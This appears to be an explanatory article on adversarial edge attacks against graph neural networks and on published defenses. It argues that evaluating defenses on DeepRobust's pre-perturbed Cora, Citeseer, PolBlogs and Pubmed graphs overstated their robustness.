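# Testing graph neural network defenses on ready-made attacked graphs, and why it overstated their robustness

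## Background: attacks on graphs and what a robustness score measures

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that classifies the nodes of a graph using their own features and those of their neighbors. An attacker can make such a model fail by adding or deleting a few edges. Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses, which change the graph, the training or the architecture to keep accuracy up under attack. From 2020 on, many of the papers that proposed a defense tested it on downloadable graphs that already contained an attacker's changes, and those changes came from attacks on a model with no defense. A 2022 re-test of seven defenses, described in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023), found that the reported robustness was roughly 40% too high.

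### Classifying papers by their citations

Much of this research uses two small citation networks, Cora and Citeseer. The nodes are scientific papers, an edge joins two papers when one cites the other, and the task is to assign each paper to its research area. The standard model is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Their version of Cora has 2,708 papers, 5,429 links and seven classes; their Citeseer has 3,327 papers, 4,732 links and six classes. Each paper has a feature vector that records its words. The model trains on the labels of 20 papers per class and then predicts the labels of others. Training uses the whole graph, including the unlabeled papers, a setting researchers call transductive.

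Dataset sizes differ somewhat between papers. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of Cora with 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, and other groups use a variant named Cora ML, so accuracies from different papers are not always comparable.

The model takes the graph as an adjacency matrix $A$, a square table with one row and one column per paper. An entry is 1 if the two papers are linked and 0 otherwise. Kipf and Welling's Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers and only 5,429 links, so nearly all entries are 0, and an attacker could add an edge at any of them.

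A GCN first adds a link from each node to itself, which keeps a paper's own words in play. It then gives the link between nodes $i$ and $j$ the weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d$ is the number of a node's links, the self-link included. With $\hat A$ for the resulting matrix and $X$ for the table of word features, the two-layer model is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W_0)\,W_1\big)$$

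Multiplying by $\hat A$ replaces each paper's vector with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbors' vectors. The matrices $W_0$ and $W_1$ hold the weights that training adjusts, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and softmax turns the final scores into class probabilities. Because $\hat A$ appears twice, a prediction depends on papers up to two links away.

Kipf and Welling measured 81.5% accuracy on Cora and 70.3% on Citeseer with the mixing step. Without it, the model is an ordinary neural network that works from the words alone, and it reached 55.1% and 46.5%. Roughly 25 percentage points of accuracy thus come from the edges, which the attacker alters.

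### Why one false edge can be enough

Edges help because papers mostly cite work from their own area, so that linked papers tend to have the same label and a similar vocabulary. The name for this tendency is homophily, and its usual measure is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. On Cora the share is 0.81, according to Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*. They also warn that the raw share can mislead when classes are few or unequal in size: a dataset named questions scores 0.84 although its links are hardly more homophilous than chance. Their preferred measure subtracts the share that random wiring would produce,

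$$h_{\text{adj}} = \frac{h_{\text{edge}} - \sum_k \bar p_k^2}{1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2}$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the fraction of all edge ends that belong to class $k$. By this measure questions falls to 0.02, while Cora stays at 0.77. Homophily on Cora is real, and a GCN profits from it.

An attacker can exploit the same mechanism by adding a false edge. Suppose the target paper has a single citation link, to a paper that has three links in all. The attacker links the target to a paper from another field that previously had one link. The target now has $d=3$, the genuine neighbor $d=4$ and the false neighbor $d=3$. In the first layer, the target's own words have weight $1/3 \approx 0.33$, the genuine neighbor's $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29$ and the false neighbor's $0.33$. The false neighbor therefore has as much weight as the target itself and more than the genuine neighbor, and the second layer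 applies the same weights again. If the target had fifty links, one more would hardly matter, so studies often scale the number of permitted changes with the number of links a target has.

Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified, linear two-layer GNN whose trained weights stay fixed. On a homophilous graph, a single change hurts the target only if it adds a connection to a different class or removes one to the same class. Changes to the target's own edges also do more damage than changes further away. They then tested real graphs with Nettack, a 2018 attack on single nodes, limiting it to one edge change per target. Of the 150 successful attacks on Cora, 149 added an edge and one deleted an edge; all 121 on Citeseer added one. Every one of these changes lowered homophily, but many edges between classes do no harm. It is therefore sensible for a defense to start by looking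 for edges between dissimilar papers, though the evidence for this comes from the edges that one attack changed.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

Studies of attacks begin with a threat model, which defines what the attacker can do. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) set out most of the vocabulary in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after training, and the model's weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, so the model learns from the altered graph. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, which introduced Nettack, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argued that poisoning is the natural case for citation networks, because in the transductive setting the training and test nodes are in the same graph, and an attacker who alters that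 graph also alters the training data.

A local attack tries to change the model's prediction for one chosen node, while a global attack tries to lower accuracy across all test nodes. Many papers call these "targeted" and "untargeted" attacks. A local attacker can edit the target's own edges or work indirectly through other nodes. For example, a fraudster might manipulate hijacked accounts to change how the model classifies an account they don't control.

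The budget $\Delta$ caps the number of edge changes. For global attacks, papers usually state it as a share of all edges, called the perturbation rate. On the Cora graph, which has 5,069 edges, a rate of 5% permits 253 changes. Even at this rate, an attacker choosing among some three million pairs of nodes has more than $10^{1100}$ possible sets of changes. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that in many settings a real adversary may not be able to change arbitrary edges.

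Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, the data and the labels. A gray-box attacker has the graph and the training labels but no access to the model, so the attacker trains a substitute, called a surrogate model, and uses it to compute the edge changes. A black-box attacker also lacks the training labels and can only query the model for its outputs. A transfer attack is one computed on a surrogate and applied to a different model.

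These terms leave out an important distinction for defenses. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense under test, while a non-adaptive attack takes no account of it. A white-box attack can still be non-adaptive. For example, an attacker with complete access to an undefended GCN can compute the most damaging edges for it and then apply them to a defended model. The attack is white-box for the GCN, but it is a non-adaptive transfer attack on the defense.

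In symbols, let $\Phi_\Delta(A)$ be the set of all graphs within $\Delta$ edge changes of the original. The poisoning attacker looks for

$$\max_{A' \in \Phi_\Delta(A)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X), y\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(A', X), y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\theta$ its weights, $y$ the labels, $\ell_{\text{train}}$ the error that training minimizes and $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ the damage the attacker wants. The optimizations are nested because training on each candidate graph $A'$ gives new weights $\theta^*$. Evasion has no inner problem, because $\theta^*$ is fixed after training on the clean graph. Poisoning is much harder to solve, and edges are either present or absent, so attackers can't take the small continuous steps that work on images. Instead they approximate, either by computing an evasion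 attack and reusing its graph for poisoning or, as in the 2019 attack Metattack, by differentiating through the training procedure itself.

For a defended model, $f$ stands for everything the defender does, including any cleaning of the graph and any special training. If the attacker replaces $f$ with a surrogate $g$, the search returns a graph on which $g$ performs badly.

### Robustness as a minimum

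The robustness of a model at budget $\Delta$ is its accuracy on the worst graph that the budget allows:

$$R_\Delta(f) = \min_{A' \in \Phi_\Delta(A)} \mathrm{acc}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X), y\big)$$

with $\theta^*$ trained on $A'$ for poisoning and on $A$ for evasion. Nobody can compute this minimum by trying every graph. What an experimenter can do is pick one graph $\hat A$ from the set and measure accuracy there. A minimum over a set is never larger than the value at any one member, so

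$$R_\Delta(f) \le \mathrm{acc}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat A, X), y\big)$$

Accuracy on an attacked graph is therefore an upper bound on robustness, and a stronger attack gives a tighter one. Even clean accuracy is an upper bound, because the set includes the original graph with zero changes.

A certificate is a proof that no graph within the attack budget can change the prediction for a given node. The share of test nodes that are both correctly classified and certified is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy that any attack within the budget can leave. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) gave the first such proofs for changes to edges. The proofs cover GNNs that combine the scores of all nodes using personalized PageRank, which weights each node by how often it is visited by a random walk that keeps restarting at the node being classified. Once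 such a model is trained, the right class's lead over a rival class is a linear function of these weights. If each node has its own budget, an efficient algorithm finds the exact worst case. A single budget for the whole graph makes the problem NP-hard, so the method instead computes a lower bound on the lead and certifies the prediction if that bound is positive.

Their proofs hold only for evasion. In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) presented what they describe as the first certificates for GNNs against poisoning. These certificates apply to changes to node features and to sufficiently wide networks. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) covers arbitrary changes to the graph by training on many subgraphs. Using more subgraphs raises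 the number of changes it can certify but lowers accuracy when there is no attack. As of June 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* still describes certificates as limited to restricted attack models and modest budgets, so most defenses have only an upper bound on their robustness.

How informative that bound is depends on how $\hat A$ was chosen. A pre-perturbed graph, one that someone attacked and stored before choosing any defense to test, is a single member of $\Phi_\Delta(A)$, found by a search against an undefended surrogate. Suppose an ordinary GCN scores 60% on it and a new defense scores 78%. The defense's robustness is then at most 78%, but it could be 75% or 25%. The result doesn't even establish that the defense is more robust than the GCN. The search targeted the GCN or a similar model, so 60% may be near the GCN's true minimum, whereas no one has yet searched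 for the graph that hurts the defense most. The comparison is therefore biased in the defense's favor. A low score on the stored graph is more informative, because the defense's minimum must be at least that low.

Transfer attacks are still worth testing against. A real attacker seldom knows everything about the model and the data, as Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge, so a defense that stops edges computed on a surrogate model has some practical value. But this shows only that the defense works against a particular kind of attacker, whereas papers on defenses have usually claimed robustness, which concerns the worst case.

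### The precedent in image classification

According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, researchers also once tested most defenses for image classifiers only against fixed and rather weak attacks. Carlini and Wagner then showed in 2017 that attackers could easily get around ten methods for detecting manipulated images. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven of the nine defenses they studied. Those seven relied, often unintentionally, on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they disrupted the signal attack algorithms follow to find damaging inputs but did not eliminate those inputs. Tramer and colleagues added in 2020 that even adaptive attacks are easy to get wrong, so a defense may survive one only because the attack was poorly designed. Adaptive attacks have since become the accepted standard for testing image defenses.

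Some graph researchers saw the same problem early. In 2019, Bojchevski and Günnemann wrote that heuristic defenses had limited use because "there is always a new attack able to break them", and they gave this as their reason for working on certificates.

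## 2018 to 2020: two attacks on an undefended model and the defenses built on their traces

According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, papers on graph defenses have mostly taken their altered graphs from two attacks, the local attack Nettack and the global attack Metattack. Both come from the Technical University of Munich, and both compute their edge changes on a simplified GCN with no defense. Other groups soon searched these changes for traces, properties that distinguish false edges from genuine ones, and built defenses that remove edges with those properties or give them less weight.

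### Nettack: one target node

Zügner and colleagues gave the attacker a target node, a budget, and a set of nodes whose links and words it could change. In a direct attack, this set contains only the target. The attack succeeds if the model, after training on the altered graph, assigns the target to a class other than its current one.

To avoid retraining the GCN for every candidate graph, Nettack uses as its surrogate a GCN without the ReLU step. With ReLU gone, the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix $W$:

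$$Z' = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A^2 X W\big)$$

Here $\hat A$ is again the matrix of link weights that the GCN uses. The attacker trains this model once on the clean graph and then holds $W$ fixed. Softmax doesn't change which class comes first, so the attacker can drop it too and compare the raw scores. For a target $v_0$ whose present class is $c_{\text{old}}$, the surrogate loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} \big[\hat A^2 X W\big]_{v_0 c} - \big[\hat A^2 X W\big]_{v_0 c_{\text{old}}}$$

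This is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the original class. It is negative while the surrogate still predicts the original class and positive once it predicts another.

Nettack scores a candidate edge by flipping it (adding it if it is absent, deleting it if it is present) and computing the new value of $\mathcal{L}_s$. This takes little computation because $XW$, a table with one row of class scores per paper, stays the same when edges change. $\hat A^2$ determines how much of each row reaches the target. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates an entry of $\hat A^2$ in constant time after a flip, so the attacker never has to multiply the matrices again. Nettack also scores changes to words. It makes the highest-scoring change, rescores all the candidates on the altered graph, and repeats until it has used up its budget. The search is greedy, so it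 never undoes a change and can miss two edges that do damage only in combination.

A small example with two classes shows how the loss changes. The target has one link, to a paper in its own field. That paper links to two others in the field, which have no further links. Let $XW$ give each paper one point for its true class and none for the other. On the clean graph, the target's true class leads by 0.89. The attacker then links the target to a paper from the other field, which has one other link, to a paper in its own field with no further links. The lead falls to 0.32. A second false link of this kind reduces it to 0.02, and after a third the wrong class leads by 0.18. In their main experiments, Zügner and colleagues set the budget at the target's number of links plus two, which allows three changes here. On the real Cora ML graph, Nettack also needed around three changes to mislead the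 surrogate.

The attacker must also keep the graph looking ordinary. In many networks the number of nodes with $x$ links falls off roughly as $x^{-\alpha}$, a pattern called a power law. Nettack fits one such curve to the link counts of the original graph, one to those of the altered graph, and one to both sets together. It then computes

$$\Lambda = -2\,l(H_0) + 2\,l(H_1)$$

where $l(H_0)$ is the log-likelihood of the counts under the shared curve and $l(H_1)$ their log-likelihood under two separate curves. A value near zero means that the link counts give an observer little reason to think the graphs differ. Nettack rejects any flip that would bring $\Lambda$ to about 0.004 or more. An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level would raise no objection below 3.84, so the limit is strict. A similar rule for words forbids adding a word that seldom occurs alongside the paper's existing ones.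 Nettack still succeeded under both rules.

### Metattack: the whole graph

Nettack holds $W$ fixed during its search, although the victim will retrain on the altered graph. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) accounted for the retraining by treating the graph as a hyperparameter, a setting such as the learning rate that is normally chosen before training. Researchers already tuned such settings by differentiating through the training run to find how a small change in the setting would affect the trained model. The paper's attack, Metattack, does the same calculation to make the trained model worse.

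Suppose training takes $T$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_t}\,\ell_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A)$$

Each step uses the graph, so the final weights $\theta_T$ depend on every entry of $A$. By the chain rule, the effect of the graph on the attacker's objective has two parts:

$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} = \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

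The first part is an edge's effect on the trained model's predictions. The second is the edge's effect on the weights during training. To compute this, the attacker works back through all $T$ training steps, which is called unrolling. Zügner and Günnemann used 100 steps.

Because an edge can't change by a small amount, Metattack uses the gradient only to rank pairs of nodes. Its score for the pair $(u,v)$ is

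$$S(u,v) = \nabla^{\text{meta}}_{a_{uv}} \cdot (1 - 2a_{uv})$$

where $a_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't. The factor reverses the sign for existing edges, so that a high score always means that a flip should do damage. Metattack flips the pair with the highest score, provided that the flip passes Nettack's test on link counts and leaves no node without links. It then trains the surrogate again from new random weights and computes new scores. A perturbation rate of 5% on Cora ML requires about 400 such rounds.

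The attacker wants to maximize the error on the test nodes but doesn't have their labels. Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes for this objective. Meta-Train maximizes the error on the training nodes, because a model that fits even those badly will probably do badly on other nodes. Meta-Self, the self-training variant, first trains the surrogate on the clean graph and uses its predictions as labels for the remaining nodes, then maximizes the error against these predicted labels. Meta-Self did better on average. They also offered versions that need less computation because they skip the unrolling and add up the gradients from training, with a weight that balances the two objectives.

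Metattack does its damage mostly through training. Zügner and Günnemann used it to alter 25% of the edges of Cora ML, then compared weights learned on the clean graph with weights learned on the altered one. The clean weights scored 85% on the clean graph and 83% on the altered graph. The weights from the altered graph scored only 52% on the clean graph. A Metattack graph is therefore a serious test under poisoning, where the model trains on the altered graph, but may be a mild one under evasion, where it trains on the clean graph.

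About 80% of Metattack's changes on Cora ML were insertions. Edges added between papers of different classes made up 71% of all changes, and deletions within a class another 15%. This pattern doesn't fully explain the attack's effect. A baseline called DICE uses every true label to make the same two kinds of changes, but picks the edges at random. With 5% of edges changed, DICE raised the GCN's error on Cora ML from 16.6% to 18.0%, while Meta-Self raised it to 24.5%. Zügner and Günnemann also compared the false edges with genuine ones by the distance between their endpoints, their number of links and their centrality, and found no clear distinction. They left open what made the edges so destructive and suggested that an answer could help defenders.

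### From the surrogate to other models

The two attacks use a surrogate for somewhat different reasons. Metattack is designed for a gray-box attacker who doesn't know even the architecture of the victim's model and so has to use another. For Nettack, the main reason is that the search would take too much computation without a simpler model. But Zügner and colleagues pointed out that attacking one model and then training another on the result also tests whether the attack transfers.

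Both papers tested their attacks on three victim models. The first was the ordinary GCN, which has a ReLU step that the surrogate lacks. The second was the Column Network, a neural network that also passes information along edges. The third was DeepWalk, which learns a position for each node from random walks through the graph, without using labels or words. A simple classifier then predicts each node's class from its position. Besides Cora ML and Citeseer, both papers used PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 linked political blogs with two classes and no word features.

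For Nettack, Zügner and colleagues used five random splits of the data. In each, they chose 40 target nodes that the surrogate classified correctly on the clean graph: the ten with the largest classification margin, the ten with the smallest, and twenty at random. Metattack changed 5% of the edges, and accuracy was measured over all unlabeled nodes. For both attacks, the victim models were trained on the altered graph.

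| Graph | Victim | Nettack: targets correct, before → after | Metattack (Meta-Self): accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | GCN | 90% → 1% | 83.4% → 75.5% |
| Cora ML | Column Network | 84% → 17% | 82.7% → 79.7% |
| Cora ML | DeepWalk | 82% → 2% | 79.7% → 71.9% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 88% → 2% | 71.5% → 65.4% |
| Citeseer | Column Network | 76% → 20% | 71.7% → 67.8% |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 71% → 1% | 65.2% → 65.4% |
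| PolBlogs | GCN | 93% → 6% | 93.6% → 77.5% |
| PolBlogs | Column Network | 92% → 47% | 92.4% → 82.1% |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 63% → 6% | 94.7% → 41.0% |

Nettack's success depended on its choice of edges. When the experimenters linked each target on Cora ML to random papers of other classes, the GCN still classified 61% of the targets correctly. The accuracy drops under Metattack look smaller because it spreads its budget over thousands of nodes, but on Citeseer the attack still made the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignores the links. Both attacks also lowered accuracy when the attacker saw only part of the graph.

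However, the attacks transferred unevenly even among undefended models. Metattack had no measurable effect on DeepWalk on Citeseer, but it cut DeepWalk's accuracy on PolBlogs by more than half. Under Nettack on PolBlogs, the Column Network still classified 47% of the targets correctly, compared with 6% for the GCN. The Column Network was not designed to resist attacks, but if someone had presented it as a defense, readers could have taken this 41-point gap as evidence of robustness. The gap may mean only that edges chosen to attack a GCN are less effective against a different model.

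The transfer experiments tested whether an attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can still harm it. One damaging graph per victim is enough to show that this is possible. Neither paper tested a defense or proposed using its altered graphs to evaluate one, and Zügner and colleagues left the design of more robust models to future work.

### Deleting links between dissimilar papers

In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) based an early defense on the changes attacks made to a target's neighbors. They observed that attacks tend to add edges rather than delete them, and to connect the target to papers with different words and labels. One of their examples is a Cora ML paper with three links. Nettack removed its link to a paper with similar words and added links to two papers that shared no words with it.

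They first tried letting the GCN learn a weight for each edge during training. After a Nettack attack on one Cora ML paper, the ordinary GCN gave the wrong class with 99.8% confidence. With learnable edge weights, it gave the right class with 91.2% confidence, and most of the edges between papers with no common words had received low weights. This was only one paper, chosen because the GCN had been most confident about it, but the result suggested a simpler defense that needs no extra learning.

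The shortcut measures how far the words of two papers $u$ and $v$ overlap, using the Jaccard similarity

$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}$$

where $M_{11}$ counts the words that occur in both papers, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count those that occur in only one. Before training, the defender deletes every edge whose similarity is zero. The GCN then trains as usual on what remains. Later papers call this defense GCN-Jaccard.

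Wu and colleagues tested the filter on 40 nodes from each of two graphs, Cora ML and Citeseer. They used Nettack, two gradient attacks adapted from image classification (FGSM and JSMA), and their own attack, IG-JSMA, which estimates an edge's effect by averaging gradients as the edge goes from absent to present. Under Nettack, the undefended GCN classified one of the 40 nodes correctly on each graph. With the filter, it classified 24 correctly on Cora ML and 31 on Citeseer. Under IG-JSMA, it classified 30 and 32 correctly with the filter. The filter barely changed accuracy on clean graphs, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer.

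With 40 nodes, the result for Nettack on Cora ML has a standard error of about eight percentage points, but an improvement from 1 node to 24 is far too large to be chance. The filter removes many of the edges that these attacks add, but the experiment can't support the paper's suggestion that the defense is "attack-independent". The four attacks search in different ways, but all compute their changes on a GCN without the filter. On that model, an edge between papers with no common words is often the most damaging one, and nothing in the attacks discourages adding it.

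An attacker who knew about the filter could restrict the attack to pairs of papers that share at least one word. The threshold is zero, so one shared word is enough for a false edge to survive. The damage this attacker could do depends on how many harmful pairs share a word, which Wu and colleagues didn't measure. The filter also needs features to compare, so they left PolBlogs out of this test.

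### Discarding the weak patterns in the graph

In 2020, Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, looked for traces of Nettack in the adjacency matrix as a whole. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. Keeping only the $r$ strongest gives the rank-$r$ approximation

$$A_r = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

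where the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ describe the pattern and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. In a citation graph the strong patterns tend to reflect large, densely linked groups of papers, and the weak ones local detail. When Entezari and colleagues plotted the singular values before and after a Nettack attack, the large values nearly coincided and the small ones differed. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe this as an effect on the high-frequency part of the spectrum.

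The reason is that Nettack changes few edges. In a direct attack with a budget of $d+2$, where $d$ is the target's number of links, all the changed edges meet at the target. On its own, a matrix with these changes has a largest singular value of $\sqrt{d+2}$. Entezari and colleagues reasoned that a rank-$r$ approximation will discard the changes if

$$\sigma_r > \sqrt{d + 2}$$

For $r = 10$, they estimated that only 0.13% of nodes in Citeseer, 0.19% in Cora ML and 0.37% in PolBlogs have enough links to violate this condition.

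The argument is based only on strength, but a weak change can still lie along one of the ten strong patterns, and the approximation then keeps part of it. An edge to a paper at the center of a large group could plausibly be such a change. Nothing in Nettack's objective favored these edges, so tests on its graphs could not show whether they were a problem.

The defense, GCN-SVD, replaces the adjacency matrix and the feature matrix with rank-10 approximations and trains a GCN on the result. Entezari and colleagues tested it with direct Nettack attacks that changed links and words, on 40 targets in each of five splits. Under attack on Citeseer, the undefended GCN classified 2% of targets correctly, and the defended model 64%. Results on the other two graphs were similar. On clean graphs, the defense lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points.

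In this work, Nettack's edges suggested the defense, its results determined the rank (10 worked best of the 5, 10, 15 and 50 tested), and its success rate was the main evidence of robustness. A defense developed this way should do well against Nettack. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe the same approach in several defenses, whose designers find a property that separates clean edges from adversarial ones, often by studying a single attack, and build a filter on it. But an attacker can restrict the search to edges that pass the filter.

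### An attack that takes the defense into account

Entezari and colleagues went further than most by designing an attack, LowBlow, aimed at the strong patterns. It starts from Nettack's changes, written as the difference $\delta A$ between the attacked and the clean matrix. It decomposes $\delta A$, replaces some of its strongest patterns with the corresponding patterns of the clean graph, and adds the modified difference back to $A$. It treats the word features in the same way. The resulting attack changes patterns that the rank-10 approximation keeps.

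The percentages below are the shares of targets that the models classified correctly. The paper gives both 6% and 9% for the undefended GCN on PolBlogs under Nettack.

| Model and attack | Citeseer | Cora ML | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean graph | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| GCN, Nettack | 2% | 1% | 6–9% |
| GCN, LowBlow | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| GCN-SVD, clean graph | 80% | 76% | 84% |
| GCN-SVD, Nettack | 64% | 59% | 62% |
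| GCN-SVD, LowBlow | 31% | 35% | 38% |

LowBlow was slightly weaker than Nettack against the undefended GCN on the two citation graphs, but it removed roughly half of the defended model's remaining accuracy on Citeseer and about 40% of it on the other two datasets. Ranking attacks by their effect on an undefended model would have put Nettack first on the citation graphs, even though LowBlow hurt the defense more.

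Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that the comparison is flawed because LowBlow produces a dense matrix with continuous values. It makes fractional changes to a great many pairs of nodes, while the usual budget lets an attacker add or delete only a few whole edges. LowBlow therefore had far more freedom than a normal attacker, but it was also weak, because it reshapes edges that Nettack had already chosen and never searches for the changes that would harm GCN-SVD most. Mujkanovic and colleagues later did much more damage to the defense while changing only whole edges.

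Entezari and colleagues concluded that GCN-SVD successfully defends against unnoticeable attacks. LowBlow altered the link counts of the best-connected nodes and failed Nettack's test for unnoticeable changes. When they kept only the edge changes that preserved the distribution of link counts, the attack's effect moved back to the weak patterns. But their evidence is a plot of singular values for one repaired version of one attack, and they report no accuracy for that version. The plot doesn't rule out a different set of edge changes that passes the link-count test and still survives the approximation.

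### Giving suspect inputs less weight

GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD clean the graph before training, while two other defenses build the protection into the model. RGCN, which Dingyuan Zhu, Peng Cui and colleagues published in 2019, represents each node as a Gaussian distribution instead of the single vector an ordinary GCN uses. Each layer passes these distributions to neighboring nodes and gives less weight to features with high variance, which are more uncertain. During training, the model draws samples from the final distributions to compute its error.

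GNNGuard, by Xiang Zhang and Marinka Zitnik (2020), is closer to GCN-Jaccard. Before a node combines information from its neighbors, GNNGuard computes the node's cosine similarity to each neighbor, which measures how nearly their vectors point in the same direction, and filters out edges with low similarity. It smooths the resulting weights from one layer to the next. Because it repeats the comparison at every layer, GNNGuard can filter edges using the model's learned representations as well as the original words, which GCN-Jaccard compares only once.

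According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, the RGCN paper tested against both poisoning and evasion, and the GNNGuard paper against poisoning only. They describe only the GCN-SVD paper and the 2021 Soft-Median-GDC paper as testing their own defense against an attacker who knows how it works. The published support for RGCN and GNNGuard therefore came from attacks that ignored RGCN's variance weights and GNNGuard's similarity filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could, for instance, look for papers from another class whose representations resemble the target's, and one who knew about the variance weights could include them in the model used to compute the edge changes.

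By 2020, researchers had generalized the traces into assumptions about clean graphs. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020) introduced Pro-GNN, a defense that learns a graph during training with the combined goals of low rank, few edges and similar neighbors.

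## 2020: DeepRobust and the release of pre-perturbed graphs

The Michigan State University researchers who developed Pro-GNN also released the attacked graphs from their experiments. Anyone could download a graph that Nettack or Metattack had altered, train a new defense on it, and compare the result with the published figures. The graphs came with DeepRobust, a software library from the same group.

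*DeepRobust* (Li, Xu et al., 2020) presented its library as a common platform for testing attacks against defenses. Earlier libraries such as Cleverhans and advertorch dealt mainly with attacks on images. DeepRobust also covered defenses and had a separate part for graphs, which contained nine attacks, four defenses, five ordinary datasets and a collection of "pre-attacked graph data". Users load this collection through the `PrePtbDataset` class.

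### What the files contain

The collection covers Cora, Citeseer, PolBlogs and Pubmed, a larger citation network. DeepRobust's *Graph Dataset* lists five strengths of each attack: perturbation rates of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% for Metattack, and one to five changes per target node for Nettack. Across the four datasets, that makes forty attacked graphs.

Each graph is the largest connected component of its dataset, the biggest group of nodes that can all reach one another along edges. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced Pro-GNN, gives the sizes below. The last two columns express the lowest and highest Metattack rates as numbers of edge changes.

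| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Changes at 5% | Changes at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | 253 | 1,267 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 6 | 183 | 917 |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 2 | 835 | 4,178 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 2,216 | 11,084 |

A stored file holds the altered adjacency matrix and, for Nettack, a list of the target nodes. The word features and labels come from the clean dataset, because these attacks changed only edges.

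All forty graphs use the same random split of the nodes, with 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Experimenters use the validation nodes to choose a model's settings and when to stop training. On Cora the split gives roughly 250 training papers, 250 validation papers and 1,990 test papers. A user can recreate it by setting the random seed to 15 or choosing the option named `prognn`. The split matters because Metattack uses the training labels in its search, so the edges it changes are meant to harm a model trained on those particular nodes.

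DeepRobust has its own versions of both attacks, but the stored graphs come from the original TensorFlow code by Zügner and his co-authors, run with default settings. For three of the datasets, the Pro-GNN team used Meta-Self, the most destructive variant of Metattack. For Pubmed, they used an approximation of it to save memory and time.

For Nettack, they targeted all test nodes with more than ten links, except on Pubmed, where they sampled 186 of the 1,860 such nodes to shorten the run. Such well-connected nodes are hard to attack. In experiments on Cora, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) found an average misclassification rate of nearly 0.9 for nodes with one link and a negligible rate for nodes with 14 or 15. The budget was also small by earlier standards. The stored graphs stop at five changes per target, whereas Zügner and colleagues had allowed the target's number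 of links plus two, which would be at least 13 for these nodes. The attack still did damage. With five changes per target on Citeseer, the undefended GCN scored 23 points lower than Pro-GNN.

The Nettack graphs are also unusual because each one combines the changes for all its targets. The team had attacked the targets one after another and let the changes accumulate, as one of the paper's authors explained in *about the details of the nettack experiment*, a discussion that Gmrylbx (2021) opened on the Pro-GNN code repository. Zügner and colleagues had designed Nettack for one target at a time. The strongest Pubmed graph contains up to 930 changes, about 2% of the edges, and a change for one target can affect others nearby. When Gmrylbx ran this procedure on 443 PolBlogs nodes with one change each, Nettack deleted 33 more edges than it added. A defense that only filters out suspicious edges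 cannot restore the deleted ones.

### From a stored graph to a reported accuracy

DeepRobust's *Introduction to Graph Defense with Examples* goes through a typical evaluation, which takes only a few lines of code. The experimenter loads Cora with the `prognn` split, then loads the version of the graph in which Metattack has changed 5% of the edges. They train and test a GCN on the clean graph to get the clean accuracy, then train a GCN on the attacked graph and measure its accuracy on the test nodes. The drop in accuracy shows how much damage the attack does without a defense.

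The example then trains two defenses, RGCN and GCN-Jaccard (with a similarity threshold of 0.03), on the same attacked graph. A researcher with a new method adds it at this point and measures its test accuracy in the same way. The procedure for the Nettack graphs differs only in averaging accuracy over the target nodes instead of all test nodes.

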